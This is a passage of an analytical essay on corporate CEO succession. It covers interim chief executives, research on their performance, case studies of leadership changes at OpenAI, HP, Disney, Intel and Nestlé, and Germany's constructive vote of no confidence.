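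A regulator could produce enough cases by introducing a requirement in stages, starting with a random half of the 3,000 largest listed companies. Boards in that half would have to keep an assessed, willing candidate available. Each half would have about 150 companies in the worst-performing tenth every year, so the comparison would take nearly five years. Boards would need to have an actual candidate, because requiring only a written policy would repeat the weakness of the existing studies.

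## The record of interim chief executives

A board with no permanent successor can still dismiss its leader if it finds someone to run the company for a few months. Ballinger and Marcel (2010), in *The use of an interim CEO during succession episodes and firm performance*, define a succession as interim when the chief executive has given up the title, the board has not announced a permanent successor, and it has named someone "interim CEO", "acting CEO" or something similar. This definition excludes deputies who cover for a leader on sick leave. It also excludes officers who do the job without the title, so counts based on titles are somewhat too low.

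### Who steps in

Corporate Board Member's *Should An “Interim CEO” Be Part of Your Succession Plan?* says that boards often choose their own chair as interim chief executive. It also recommends other directors who have run a company, and retired chief executives from the same industry. The audio company Sonos made a director, Tom Conrad, its interim chief when its chief executive resigned in 2025, and gave him the permanent job that July. Finance chiefs have stepped in at HP and Intel. In October 2015 the chemicals company DuPont chose a director, Edward Breen. A week later United Airlines appointed its general counsel, Brett Hart, because its chief executive had had a heart attack, the magazine CFO reported.

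Each choice of interim chief executive has a drawback. A finance chief knows the accounts and the staff, but may have to do two jobs. A chair has more authority, but the other directors have to supervise the person who normally leads them. A retired chief executive has the experience, but must learn the company's business and may decline. Corporate Board Member therefore advises boards to ask such people to serve well before they need them.

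Boards usually ask an interim chief executive to keep the company running while they search for a permanent one. Even an interim with full legal powers may hesitate to use them. Esade's *Why boards hesitate to replace struggling CEOs after interim leadership* quotes one who did not want to hire expensive people or commit millions of dollars "just a few weeks before someone permanent was named". Such caution can be sensible. If the permanent leader is likely to cancel a new factory, a few months' delay costs less than starting to build it. But a company that is losing customers cannot always wait, and if the board dismissed its leader over a failing strategy, that strategy may continue for as long as the interim stays.

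### How common interims are

Challenger, Gray & Christmas reports what share of new chief executives are interims at US employers of all kinds, not only listed companies.

| Period | New chief executives | Share who were interims | Date of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,016 | 13% | February 2026 |
| 2025 | 1,842 | 12% | February 2026 |
| January to July 2025 | 1,237 | 14% | August 2025 |
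| January to July 2025 | 1,256 | 21% | August 2026 |
| January to July 2026 | 942 | 13% | August 2026 |

About one new chief executive in eight is an interim, according to the full-year figures in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *CEO Turnover Ticks Up to End the Year* (2026) and the latest figures in the firm's *July CEO Exits Fall to 120* (2026).

Interim leaders made up 15.9% of new chief executives in the first half of 2025, up from 9% a year earlier, according to the corrected figures in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *CEOs Stay Put in July* (2025). The firm had previously put the 2025 share at one third, but withdrew that figure because a data error had inflated the count. The withdrawn figure still circulates, including in Corporate Board Member.

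The firm's figures for 2025 still conflict, so it is unclear how much interim appointments rose that year. Its August 2026 report counts 283 interims in the first seven months of 2025, but 12% of the full year's 1,842 appointments would be only about 220. Interim appointments probably did rise, because more interims have since finished their terms. In the first seven months of 2026, 66 chief executives left because their interim period was over, up from 51 a year earlier, although total exits fell by 23%.

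These departures also inflate the exit counts. If an interim serves for four months and then hands over to someone else, the firm records two exits for one change of leader. In 2025, 78 of the 2,032 exits it recorded were departures of interims whose period had ended.

These percentages cover retirements and resignations as well as dismissals. The share of dismissals followed by an interim is likely to be much higher, since almost half the companies in Farah and Li's sample of forced exits had no permanent successor to name.

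### Interims who want the permanent job

The firm's August 2026 count shows 121 interim appointments in the first seven months of the year and 37 interims who became permanent. Some of the 37 may have started in 2025, but an interim evidently has a fair chance of keeping the job. In Fortune (2024), Andrew Challenger, an executive at the firm, describes an interim appointment as a possible trial run and points out that replacing an interim is much less disruptive than replacing a permanent leader.

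A trial as interim lets the board learn about a candidate while the replacement cost C in the decision rule is low. Everyone expects an interim appointment to end, so the board can let it lapse without a public dismissal or a large severance payment.

Interim chief executives who want the permanent job have a reason to make their results look good. According to CFO, a study in the Academy of Management Journal found that interims manipulated earnings considerably more than permanent successors did, and that this improved their chances of promotion. A board that relies on a few months of profits may therefore promote an interim who has moved income from next year into this one. Directors who already know the candidate's work depend less on those figures. Andrew McKenna, a former chairman of McDonald's, objected to interims altogether and compared appointing one to "buying something on trial",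 according to Esade.

### When boards appoint an interim

*The Selection of an Interim CEO*, by Mooney, Semadeni and Kesner, examined 375 successions between 1998 and 2005 to see what led boards to choose a temporary leader. Boards were more likely to choose one if they had forced out the previous chief executive and had no heir apparent, or if the previous chief executive had served only briefly.

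The first condition matters most for credible dismissal because it confirms that some boards dismiss a leader with no successor ready and use an interim to fill the gap. The second probably has a related cause, since a board that recently hired a leader has had little time to develop the next one. Cvijanović and colleagues compared companies with and without succession plans and found that preparation seems to reduce the need for interims.

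Companies that appoint interims tend to be in trouble already, which makes interims look worse than they are. Suppose that 100 healthy companies and 100 troubled ones change leaders. In the following year, the healthy companies earn 4% on their assets and the troubled ones lose 2%, whoever is in charge. If 10 of the healthy companies and 50 of the troubled ones appoint interims, the companies with interims lose 1% on average, while the others earn about 1.9%. Interims have no effect on returns in this invented example, but they appear to lower them by almost three percentage points.

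Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing companies with similar past results, but some of it will remain because a board often knows about trouble that has not yet appeared in the accounts.

### Results while the interim serves

Ballinger and Marcel found that publicly traded US companies widely used interim chief executives and performed worse while an interim was in charge. Both the size of this effect and the company's chances of long-term survival depended on whether the interim also chaired the board. A chair can speak for the board and may feel freer to make decisions than a finance chief who expects to return to their old job. But a chair who runs the company also has less independent supervision, at a time when the company may need more.

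Intintoli, Zhang and Davidson (2014), in *The impact of CEO turnover on firm performance around interim successions*, grouped interim appointments by how the previous leader had left. They found poor performance only after voluntary departures, which preceded roughly a quarter of the appointments, and not after forced ones. After voluntary departures, operating results suffered, but share performance was not significantly worse.

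The worst results did not follow the forced departures, as they would have if troubled companies did badly whoever led them. One reason may be that a dismissal disrupts the company but also removes someone who was doing the job badly, and this benefit can hide the harm from the disruption. Share prices support this explanation. After economists adjust for the expected benefit of replacing a poor performer, investors react worse to a departure when the company has not named a successor than when it has. The difference is larger at companies in volatile conditions and at those that have abandoned a plan to promote a successor they had groomed.

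Voluntary departures that lead to an interim are also unusual, because a leader who retires normally gives the board time to find a successor. If the board still had no successor, it may have been poorly run, or the leader may have left suddenly because they saw trouble coming. Either could lower profits through no fault of the interim.

The finding on forced departures is more relevant to a board considering a dismissal, and it is encouraging because it weakens the claim that a board without a permanent successor has to keep a failing leader. But Intintoli and colleagues did not find that interims are harmless in general, and a study that finds no significant damage may have missed moderate damage. *Reassessing the Impact of Interim CEOs*, in strategy+business, makes the stronger claim that temporary appointments "rarely result in poor firm performance". If results were poor in the voluntary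 cases, which were a quarter of the total, "rarely" is an exaggeration.

### Executives who leave in the meantime

More managers below the top job also leave during an interim succession than when one permanent leader directly follows another. Esade attributes this to internal candidates competing for the post and to strong performers going elsewhere because they do not know who their next boss will be.

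Departures are even more common when the board fired the previous chief executive or when the interim is also the chair. The second result complicates the case for having the chair step in. The board may be using the interim period to reshape the management team, which a chair would have the authority to do. Executives might also take a chair's appointment as a sign that the board does not trust any of them with the job.

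When executives leave during the interim period after a firing, the company tends to perform worse later. This seems to conflict with the finding of Intintoli and colleagues that interims after forced departures do not lead to poor results. Both can be true if the damage is concentrated at companies where many executives leave. Executives may also leave because they can see the company is failing, in which case their departure is a symptom of its problems.

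The departures affect succession as well as profits, because the people who leave are often the ones the board would consider next time. Suppose a company has three internal candidates when it dismisses its leader. The board appoints an interim, searches for five months and hires an outsider, and two of the candidates then take jobs elsewhere. If the outsider fails, the board has only one of the original three left to consider.

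### Whether a longer search pays

An interim is meant to give the board time to choose well. Rivolta (2018), in *Worth the wait?*, compared how companies performed after unplanned departures by how long they took to appoint a successor. Companies that took longer generally performed better, but those with more volatile share prices and those that had lost their chief executive to another employer did worse after a delay.

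Langan and Deuschel (2025), in *Interim CEO Successions*, reached a less favourable result. They studied successions at S&P 1500 companies from 2002 to 2016 and found that companies generally performed worse under permanent chief executives who followed an interim than under those who took over directly. The difference was smaller where the board would have found it harder to gather and assess the information needed to choose a leader, which suggests that the extra time helps some boards choose.

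Much of the disagreement may come from what each study compares. Rivolta's sample includes only boards that had lost their leader unexpectedly, and compares those that waited with those that appointed someone quickly. Langan and Deuschel's comparison group includes every kind of direct succession, so many of its boards would have had a successor ready and a retirement date agreed. Both results can therefore be right. A board does best if it has prepared a successor, but one that has not may do better to search than to appoint whoever is available.

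Selection could bias the two studies in opposite directions. Rivolta's comparison may make delay look better than it is, because a company in crisis may have to fill the post within days while a sound one has time to search. Langan and Deuschel's may make the interim period look more harmful than it was, because the companies that needed an interim were probably in worse condition.

A second paper by the same economist, *Does Lead Time in CEO Succession Matter?* (Rivolta, 2018), compared planned retirements with departures caused by death or illness from 1999 to 2008. Companies with planned retirements had more time to prepare, and the change disrupted them less. Longer preparation was also associated with better share performance and operating results. Deaths and illnesses are useful for this comparison because they are seldom a response to poor results. Planned retirements are less useful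 because a leader is more likely to reach the agreed date if the company is doing well.

Time to search for a successor is more useful before a departure than after it, because the company still has a permanent leader. A board that intends to dismiss its chief executive usually cannot announce the date six months ahead, since the chief executive would either fight the decision or lose authority over the staff. The board can gain that time only by assessing candidates as part of its normal work, before it has decided on a dismissal.

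### Why the next dismissal is harder

An interim may solve the board's immediate problem, but the permanent successor may also perform badly. Langan (2026), in *Are boards reluctant to remove poorly performing successors to interim CEOs?*, found that chief executives who had followed an interim were considerably less likely to leave early in their tenure because of poor performance than those who had followed a permanent leader. Boards normally respond strongly to poor results when deciding on an early removal, but this response (turnover-performance sensitivity) was weak for leaders who followed an interim, according to Esade's account of the research.

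Langan considered two motives for directors' caution about removing a leader who had followed an interim. Directors might want to protect their own reputations, since removing a leader they had just spent months choosing would mean admitting a mistake. Or they might fear that another change would harm the company. The evidence pointed mainly to fear of harm. Directors who owned more shares, and so had more to lose if the company suffered, were even more cautious.

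This test is informative but not decisive. Directors with large shareholdings may differ in other ways, such as having served longer or being closer to management. Von Meyerinck and colleagues also found that a dismissal with no successor ready damages directors' reputations. A board that has already used an interim after a dismissal may have suffered that damage once and be unwilling to risk it again.

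If Langan is right about the motive, the reluctance belongs under the replacement cost, C, not the directors' personal cost, P. A model in which C is the same for every change of leader would count this reluctance as part of P, and so overstate P.

The fear may be justified, because early exits of leaders who had followed an interim were associated with falls in the company's market performance. Esade suggests that investors see another change as a sign of deeper problems, citing Yahoo, which had five chief executives in three years. But the falls don't prove that the removals were mistakes, because a board that removes a second leader so soon is likely to be in serious difficulty, and the share price might have fallen just as far if it had kept that leader.

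The boards' patience may also have less worrying explanations. A new leader who takes over after a dismissal and several months of postponed decisions inherits problems, so poor early results are weak evidence of their ability. A board that has searched for months may also have good reason to be confident in its choice. In Geelen and Hajda's model, a board that is already fairly sure of its leader barely changes its view after a bad year. Under either explanation, the low sensitivity would reflect a sensible judgement about the leader rather than a fear of further change. Neither easily explains why directors with more shares were more cautious.

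Another possibility is that passive boards are both more likely to need an interim, because they neglect succession, and slower to dismiss anyone. The interim would then be a sign of a weak board and have no effect on the next dismissal. This probably does not explain the whole result, because many of the boards that used an interim had recently forced out a chief executive. Intintoli and colleagues found that only about a quarter of interims followed voluntary departures.

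An interim period could change the board's next decision, as the invented figures used earlier for the decision rule show. The insider was worth 115 and the incumbent 100, and a change would have cost the company 8 and the directors 4, so dismissal was worthwhile (15 against 12). Now suppose the company has just been through an interim period, and another change would cost it 14 because staff and investors are already uneasy. The total cost rises to 18, so the board keeps the incumbent. If the insider left during the interim period, the gain also falls, to 10, because the best available replacement is an unknown outsider worth 110.

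An emergency interim appointment can make it possible to dismiss one chief executive but make the threat to dismiss the next less credible, because the successor can also see that another dismissal is less likely. Suppose the successor rates the harm of losing the job at 10 and the harm of giving way to the board on some issue at 2. They will give way only if they think the probability of being dismissed for refusing is above 20%. If that probability would normally be 30% but is 10% after an interim period, the board has lost its influence over the issue, even though its legal powers are the same.

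This loss can outweigh the benefit of a more careful search. Suppose a poor leader costs the company 5 a year. If a hurried appointment has a 40% chance of producing a poor leader, whom the board would remove after two years, the expected loss is 4. If appointing an interim and searching properly reduces that chance to 30%, but the board then keeps a poor leader for four years, the expected loss is 6. The search would have to cut the chance to 20% to break even, before counting the disruption of the interim period.

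The numbers are invented, and the balance changes if the board's reluctance to dismiss another chief executive fades sooner. Langan's finding concerns early departures, so that reluctance may fade as the company settles. A board can speed this up by starting to assess possible successors as soon as it has filled the post, and by persuading the best rejected candidates to stay. A director who has served as interim and returned to the board is also a more credible stand-in the second time, because the other directors have seen that person do the job.

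## Five replacements, from hurried to prepared

A board can dismiss its chief executive with a vote, but for the dismissal to last, it needs a replacement whom staff, investors and business partners will accept, and it has to stick to its decision until that person is in charge. OpenAI's board dismissed its leader in November 2023 and took him back within five days. The dismissals at HP, Disney, Intel and Nestlé lasted, but the boards differed widely in how well they knew the replacement and how long they took to appoint one.

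### OpenAI, November 2023

A six-member nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president. On 16 November the other four signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive (Field, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). They announced the change the next day and said they were starting a search for a permanent successor (Robison, 2023).

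Much of the evidence about what happened next comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Witnesses gave depositions in 2025, and the court released many of them in early 2026. In May 2026, a jury rejected Musk's claims (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The witnesses were defending their own conduct, so their testimony is more reliable on what happened than on why.

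Murati was available, and the directors knew her work, but they did not have her support. She had supplied most of the screenshots in a 52-page memo criticising Altman, which Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, wrote for the independent directors. Helen Toner, one of those directors, testified that Murati did not want to serve unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati's own backing would have done much to legitimise it, but that Murati did not realise this.

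By Sunday 19 November, Murati was planning to rehire Altman and Brockman, according to Robison (2023). The board was already looking for someone else. It offered the job to Nat Friedman, a former head of the software site GitHub, and Alex Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI. Clark and Mascarenhas reported in *Former GitHub CEO Friedman, Scale AI Founder Wang Declined OpenAI Top Job* that both declined. Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, turned down both the job and a merger, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (2023). Sutskever, however, testified that he did not know which side first proposed the merger, and that Anthropic's leaders were excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles.

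Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video streaming site Twitch, agreed that night to become interim chief executive. He was at least the fourth person the board had approached, according to Palazzolo's *Anthropic Goes It Alone*. The directors were trying to do in one weekend, after the dismissal, work that succession advisers recommend doing over two or three years beforehand.

Meanwhile Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered to hire every employee to work under Altman. More than 700 of about 770 staff signed a letter threatening to accept, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed. He testified that he withdrew his support for the dismissal because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed", according to Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to reinstate Altman. Of the four directors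 who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Altman was still chief executive when the trial ended in 2026.

It is unclear whether a ready successor would have changed the outcome. The staff letter gives some reason to think so, because the signatories complained that the board had replaced Murati within two days "against the best interests of the company". If she had agreed beforehand to take the job and explained her own concerns about Altman to her colleagues, some might have waited.

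But staff had other reasons to want Altman back. The board never told them what he had done wrong, except that he had not been consistently candid. They also had money at stake. While Microsoft was discussing the mass hiring, OpenAI's chief operating officer estimated that paying employees for their shares, excluding Sutskever's, would cost $25 billion. That would average more than $30 million each if current staff held all of those shares. By following Altman, they could hope either to save OpenAI or to have Microsoft compensate them. An outside successor with a signed contract would have faced the same workforce with the same offer from Microsoft.

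The directors also handled the dismissal badly. Altman testified that he had warned them a blog post would throw things into chaos, Lopatto reported from the trial. Murati testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted", according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle over OpenAI*. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

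Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if Altman had not returned. She helped bring him back, so she has a reason to think it was necessary, and signing a letter that threatens resignation is easier than resigning. Still, the directors would have had to risk the company to find out how many people would leave.

### HP, 2010 to 2011

The computer maker HP forced out its chief executive, Mark Hurd, in August 2010 after an allegation of sexual harassment. An inquiry found that he had not broken the company's harassment policy but had broken its standards of business conduct, partly through inaccurate expense reports. Investors thought highly of Hurd, and HP had no permanent successor. Cathie Lesjak, the finance chief, became interim chief executive and ruled herself out of the permanent job.

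Fifty-five days after Hurd left, the board chose Léo Apotheker, who would start on 1 November, according to HP (2010). He had lost his job running the German software company SAP earlier that year. The Associated Press (2010) reported that most analysts had expected an insider or an outsider with a stronger record.

Only four of the twelve directors interviewed Apotheker, and most of the other eight never met him in person, according to a New York Times report by James Stewart that Gizmodo's *HP’s Board Hired Its Failed CEO Without Even Meeting Him First* summarises. The search committee urged the other directors to meet him before the final vote. One who had not told Stewart that the directors were exhausted by infighting. The board had 55 days, long enough to arrange a meeting, but the first dismissal seems to have left it too tired and divided to examine the replacement properly.

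The directors faced other consequences for that dismissal. Shareholders sued over Hurd's severance package, worth more than $40 million, arguing that the board should have fired him instead of letting him resign with a payment. Fortune (2011) reported that about half of investors later voted against HP's executive pay. In January 2011 HP replaced four directors, including the two who had led the effort to remove Hurd. A person familiar with the matter told the Associated Press (2011) that at least two of the four had lost their seats because of how they handled his departure.

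Apotheker wanted to turn HP towards business software. In August 2011 he announced a plan to buy the software company Autonomy for about $10 billion, and said HP might spin off its personal computer business. HP lost $16 billion in market value, and within days analysts were calling for his removal, according to Fortune (2011). The board dismissed him on 22 September, after less than 11 months in the job.

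This time HP had a replacement, Meg Whitman, a former head of the online marketplace eBay who had joined the board that January. Silicon UK's *HP Axes Apotheker And Appoints Meg Whitman As CEO* reports that HP made her permanent chief executive at once, although many observers had expected an interim appointment. She ran the company until it split in two in 2015, then led one of the halves until 2018.

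Whitman was one of five new directors who all had close business ties to Apotheker, according to CRN's *HP's Reshuffled Board Approved By Shareholders*. ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, had criticised his part in choosing them. The board dismissed him despite those ties and replaced him with Whitman, whom he had helped to recruit.

An unready board explains only part of Apotheker's failure. Fortune pointed out that his strategy should have surprised nobody who had read his CV, since he had spent 20 years at SAP. The directors could have foreseen it without meeting him, and they approved the Autonomy purchase. Whitman kept the personal computer business but completed the purchase, and in 2012 HP wrote off $8.8 billion, most of what it had paid. A longer search might have found someone better, but it would not have stopped a board that liked the strategy from choosing someone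 to carry it out.

### Disney, 2020 to 2026

Disney had years to prepare for the retirement of Bob Iger, its chief executive since 2005. In 2011 it announced that he would step down in 2015. The board then postponed his departure four times, to 2016, 2018, 2019 and the end of 2021. In 2015 it made Tom Staggs chief operating officer, and outsiders regarded him as the heir. He left the following year when the directors would not assure him of the top job.

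In February 2020 Iger stepped down early, and Bob Chapek, the head of Disney's theme parks, took over the same day. Chapek seemed a prepared successor because he had worked at Disney for 27 years, had run its largest division and wanted the job. But Iger stayed on as executive chairman until the end of 2021 and kept control of creative work, so the directors could not see before then how Chapek would do alone.

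Disney closed most of its parks within weeks because of the pandemic. Chapek later clashed with staff over his response to a Florida law restricting teaching about sexual orientation, and upset creative executives by giving a separate division control of their budgets. The board still renewed his contract for three years in June 2022. In November Disney reported a quarterly loss of almost $1.5 billion on streaming, and its shares fell 13% in a day. The board dismissed him on 20 November.

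Iger, then 71, returned the same day. The board did not need to assess him, because he had already run Disney for almost 15 years. Staff and investors knew him, and he was available. Few boards have such a person, since a former chief executive may be too old, be working for a competitor, or have left in disgrace. Bringing one back also means the board must still find a successor. Disney gave Iger two years and told him to help develop one, then extended his contract in 2023 to the end of 2026.

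The next search was much more deliberate. In 2024 James Gorman, who had recently overseen his own succession as head of the bank Morgan Stanley, took charge of the board's succession committee. That October Disney said it would name a successor in early 2026 and Gorman would become chairman. The committee considered outsiders and several division heads. In February 2026 the board chose Josh D'Amaro, who ran the parks and cruises, and he took over in March, more than three years after Iger's return. Dana Walden, another leading candidate, stayed at the company, at least initially, as president and chief creative officer.

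D'Amaro took over too recently for his results to show whether the longer search led to a better choice. Although he came from the same job as Chapek, he did not have to lead the company through a pandemic, which makes their results harder to compare. The handover is a clearer improvement because Iger gave up executive authority and stayed only as an adviser and director until the end of 2026.

Chapek's dismissal is therefore hard to blame on an unready successor. The board had watched him for years in another job, but it renewed his contract five months before dismissing him, so at that point it had either not recognised his weaknesses or thought them tolerable. Iger's continued presence, the pandemic and the cost of streaming, which Disney had entered under Iger, may all have mattered more than how well the board had originally assessed Chapek.

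### Intel, December 2024 to March 2025

The chipmaker Intel announced on 2 December 2024 that Pat Gelsinger had retired the day before. The board had told him to retire or be removed. He was less than four years into an expensive plan to make Intel a leading manufacturer of chips for other companies, and Intel had lost $16.6 billion in the previous quarter.

Intel had no permanent successor. David Zinsner, the finance chief, and Michelle Johnston Holthaus, head of the PC chip division, became joint interim chief executives, while the chairman, Frank Yeary, took on a larger role. Splitting the job gave the company one leader who knew the accounts and another who knew the products. Holthaus also changed the company's product plans while in the interim role, cancelling the commercial release of Falcon Shores, a planned AI chip, in January.

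On 12 March the board named Lip-Bu Tan, a former head of the chip-design software company Cadence, and he started six days later, 107 days after Gelsinger left. The directors knew Tan well. He had served on the board for two years before leaving in August 2024, reportedly because he disagreed with how Intel was carrying out its turnaround. So the board knew of a suitable candidate when it acted, but it had not chosen him or secured his agreement. Intel could have avoided much of the delay by asking Tan before December whether he would take the job and on what terms.

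How much harm the delay did is hard to tell, because nothing that followed can be confidently traced to Intel's 107 days of interim leadership. Intel's factories were losing money before Gelsinger left and kept losing money under Tan, who cut thousands of jobs. In August 2025 President Trump demanded Tan's resignation over his business ties to China, but Tan stayed, and that month the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the company. Holthaus left in September.

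### Nestlé, September 2025

On 1 September 2025 the Swiss food company Nestlé dismissed its chief executive, Laurent Freixe, with immediate effect. An investigation had found that he broke the company's code of conduct through an undisclosed romantic relationship with a direct subordinate. In the same announcement the board named Philipp Navratil, the head of Nestlé's Nespresso coffee business, as the permanent successor.

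Navratil had joined the company in 2001 and had sat on its executive board since January. In October he announced 16,000 job cuts over two years, about 6% of the workforce, and the shares rose sharply. An interim leader would have found it hard to start cuts on that scale.

The speed of the appointment does not prove that Nestlé always had a successor ready. An employee complaint had led to a first inquiry, which did not substantiate the allegations. The board then ordered a second one under the chairman, Paul Bulcke, and the lead independent director, Pablo Isla, with outside lawyers. This gave the directors time to choose a replacement in case the allegations proved true. However, Nestlé had also immediately replaced Mark Schneider with an insider, Freixe, in August 2024. Its directors probably know several senior managers well, since they were able to do this twice in about a year.

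Although Freixe had worked at Nestlé for almost 40 years when he got the job, the board did not foresee the conduct that ended his tenure. Having a successor also did not protect the chairman, Bulcke. Investors were unhappy about two dismissals in such a short time, and Bulcke handed over to Isla in October 2025, six months earlier than planned.

### Acting without a permanent successor

| Leader who left | Who took over at once | Wait for a permanent leader | What happened next |
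|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI | Murati, then Shear, both interims | None appointed | Altman returned after five days |
| Hurd, HP | Lesjak, an interim | 87 days | The board dismissed Apotheker within 11 months |
| Apotheker, HP | Whitman | None | Whitman led HP until it split in 2015 |
| Chapek, Disney | Iger | None | Iger handed over to D'Amaro in 2026 |
| Gelsinger, Intel | Zinsner and Holthaus, both interims | 107 days | Tan began a large cost-cutting programme |
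| Freixe, Nestlé | Navratil | None | Navratil announced 16,000 job cuts |

OpenAI, HP in 2010 and Intel all dismissed their leaders without having a permanent successor, so readiness is not strictly necessary for a dismissal. It is not strictly necessary for making a dismissal last, either. HP and Intel each ran under interims for about three months, and neither board had to take its old leader back.

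Unlike Murati at OpenAI, the interims at HP and Intel accepted their boards' decisions. Lesjak did not want the permanent job, and Zinsner and Holthaus did not campaign for Gelsinger's return. Murati campaigned for Altman's return, which left OpenAI's board without the person it was relying on to keep the staff. She met the definition of a ready successor in ability but not in willingness. Directors planning a dismissal cannot easily ask a deputy whether they would be willing to take over, because the deputy might tell the incumbent. They can ask in a routine succession review, when no dismissal is being considered.

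The dismissed leader's alternatives also mattered. Hurd joined the software company Oracle a month after leaving HP, but he went alone, whereas Altman had an offer that included almost all of OpenAI's staff. In effect the staff had a fallback before the board did, which made their threat to leave more credible than the board's threat to carry on without them.

Under the decision rule, a board estimates the replacement cost C before it votes, but part of that cost depends on how others react afterwards. In the earlier invented example, promoting the assessed insider brought a gain of 15 at a total cost of 12. Suppose that after the vote so many staff threaten to resign that the company would lose another 20 unless the old leader returned. The board would then do better to reverse its decision, even if it still thinks the insider is the better leader. Anyone who can cause such a loss can therefore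 overturn a dismissal that was sensible when the board made it.

A ready successor reduces this risk only if people would follow them. Iger could take over Disney in a day because staff and investors already trusted him. Shear may have been an able manager, but few people at OpenAI had any reason to trust him, and a thorough assessment by the directors would not have changed that by Monday morning.

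Serving on the board is another way to prepare a successor. Whitman had been an HP director for eight months when she took over, and Tan had spent two years on Intel's board. OpenAI's directors had been trying to add members before November 2023, but Toner testified that Altman contributed significantly to a deadlock over adding another specialist in AI safety. A larger board might have included someone who could run the company for a few months. It might also have included more of Altman's supporters, since he was proposing candidates too, and then it might not have dismissed him.

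How well the directors knew the replacement does not reliably predict success. Most of HP's directors barely knew Apotheker, who failed, but Disney's directors had known Chapek for years and dismissed him too. A board can know a person's record well and still misjudge how they will do in a different job.

### Dismissals that never happened

All five companies are famous, and journalists wrote about them because something dramatic happened. Most dismissals get little attention. A board with a well-prepared successor may persuade a failing leader to retire quietly, so the most successful examples of readiness are probably the hardest to find.

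More important, every one of these boards dismissed its leader. Suppose 100 boards have a failing leader and half have a successor ready. If 20 of the 50 prepared boards dismiss their leader and only 5 of the 50 unprepared ones do, someone who studied only the 25 dismissals would find that a fifth took place without a successor ready. They could correctly conclude that readiness is not necessary, but they could not tell that it had made dismissal four times as likely, because they would not see the 45 unprepared boards that kept a failing leader.

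Comparing these companies with companies in general partly addresses this problem. In Farah and Li's sample of forced exits, 49% of companies had no permanent successor to name, compared with 51% in the 2010 survey by Heidrick & Struggles and Stanford. If lacking a successor strongly deterred dismissal, the first figure should be well below the second. But companies without a successor may also have more failing leaders, which would hide the deterrent effect. The two samples also cover different sets of companies, and a board that announces a search may privately have a candidate. The similar figures are a reason to doubt that unreadiness is an absolute barrier, but they support little beyond that.

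Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership of OpenAI for about a year before the board acted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He testified that removal had not seemed feasible until several directors left and most of those who remained were no longer obviously friendly with Altman. If the departing directors had stayed, the board probably would not have dismissed him. It had no successor ready when it did.

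## States and public services that keep a replacement ready

Company directors can put off choosing a successor indefinitely, but some states and public services have a rule that settles in advance who takes over. Germany's parliament can remove a chancellor only by electing another, many monarchies gave the throne to the ruler's eldest son, and British law obliges the government to keep trains running when a private operator loses its contract. All three prevent a vacancy, but some also make the incumbent harder to remove.

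### Removing a chancellor by electing another

Under Article 67 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, the Bundestag (the lower house of parliament) can remove the chancellor only by electing a successor with the votes of a majority of its members. At least 48 hours must pass between the motion and the vote. Political scientists call this procedure a constructive vote of no confidence. In an ordinary vote of no confidence, a majority only has to agree that the government should go.

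The drafters of the Basic Law wanted to avoid the instability of the Weimar Republic, where parties with nothing else in common could unite against a chancellor. In September 1932 the Nazis and the Communists both voted against Franz von Papen, who lost by 512 votes to 42, though the two parties could never have agreed on his replacement.

The same rule can protect an unpopular leader. Suppose a governing party has 40 of 100 seats, and two opposition parties that refuse to work together have 30 each. An ordinary no-confidence vote would remove the government by 60 to 40. Under a constructive vote, neither opposition party can get its candidate past 30 votes, so the government survives.

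Germany has used Article 67 twice. In April 1972, after defections had cost Willy Brandt's coalition its majority, the Christian Democrats proposed their leader, Rainer Barzel, as chancellor. Barzel needed 249 votes and got 247. Brandt kept his job, but the next day the Bundestag split evenly over his budget, and he had to arrange an early election, which he won. The vote is a poor test of the rule because East Germany's foreign intelligence service had bribed at least one Christian Democrat to withhold his support.

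In October 1982 the Free Democrats, a small liberal party, left Helmut Schmidt's coalition and helped to elect Helmut Kohl with 256 votes, seven more than he needed. Piersig's *Reconsidering Constructive Non-Confidence for Canada* reports that two-thirds of 1,622 voters surveyed that November were dissatisfied with how the government had changed hands. The Free Democrats had supported Kohl on condition that an election would follow, so he deliberately lost a confidence vote to trigger one, which was held in March 1983. He could legally have governed until 1984, but even the party he had ousted agreed that the voters should decide.

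Spain has a similar rule, and its parliament used it to remove a prime minister for the first time in June 2018, shortly after a court found that Mariano Rajoy's party had benefited from a corruption scheme. Pedro Sánchez, whose Socialists had fewer than a quarter of the seats, replaced him by 180 votes to 169. But the parties that had united against Rajoy did not all support Sánchez's programme. Parliament rejected his budget the following February, and he called an election for April 2019.

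More recently in Germany, the rule protected Olaf Scholz after his coalition collapsed in November 2024. His opponents could not replace him because the Christian Democrats refused to rely on votes from the far-right AfD. Scholz could therefore choose when to call his own confidence vote under Article 68, which does not require parliament to name a successor. He lost it in December, when 394 of the 733 members voted against him, but he remained chancellor through an election and coalition talks until May 2025.

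### Whether the rule lengthens governments

Piersig counted 12 constructive votes of no confidence in Germany, Spain, Belgium, Poland, Slovenia and Hungary before 2018. Only five came from parties that expected to change the government. Four of those succeeded, three of them in Slovenia, where the new governments lasted 6 to 15 months. In two other cases, a governing party used the procedure to replace its own prime minister. In the remaining five, parties with no chance of winning were seeking publicity.

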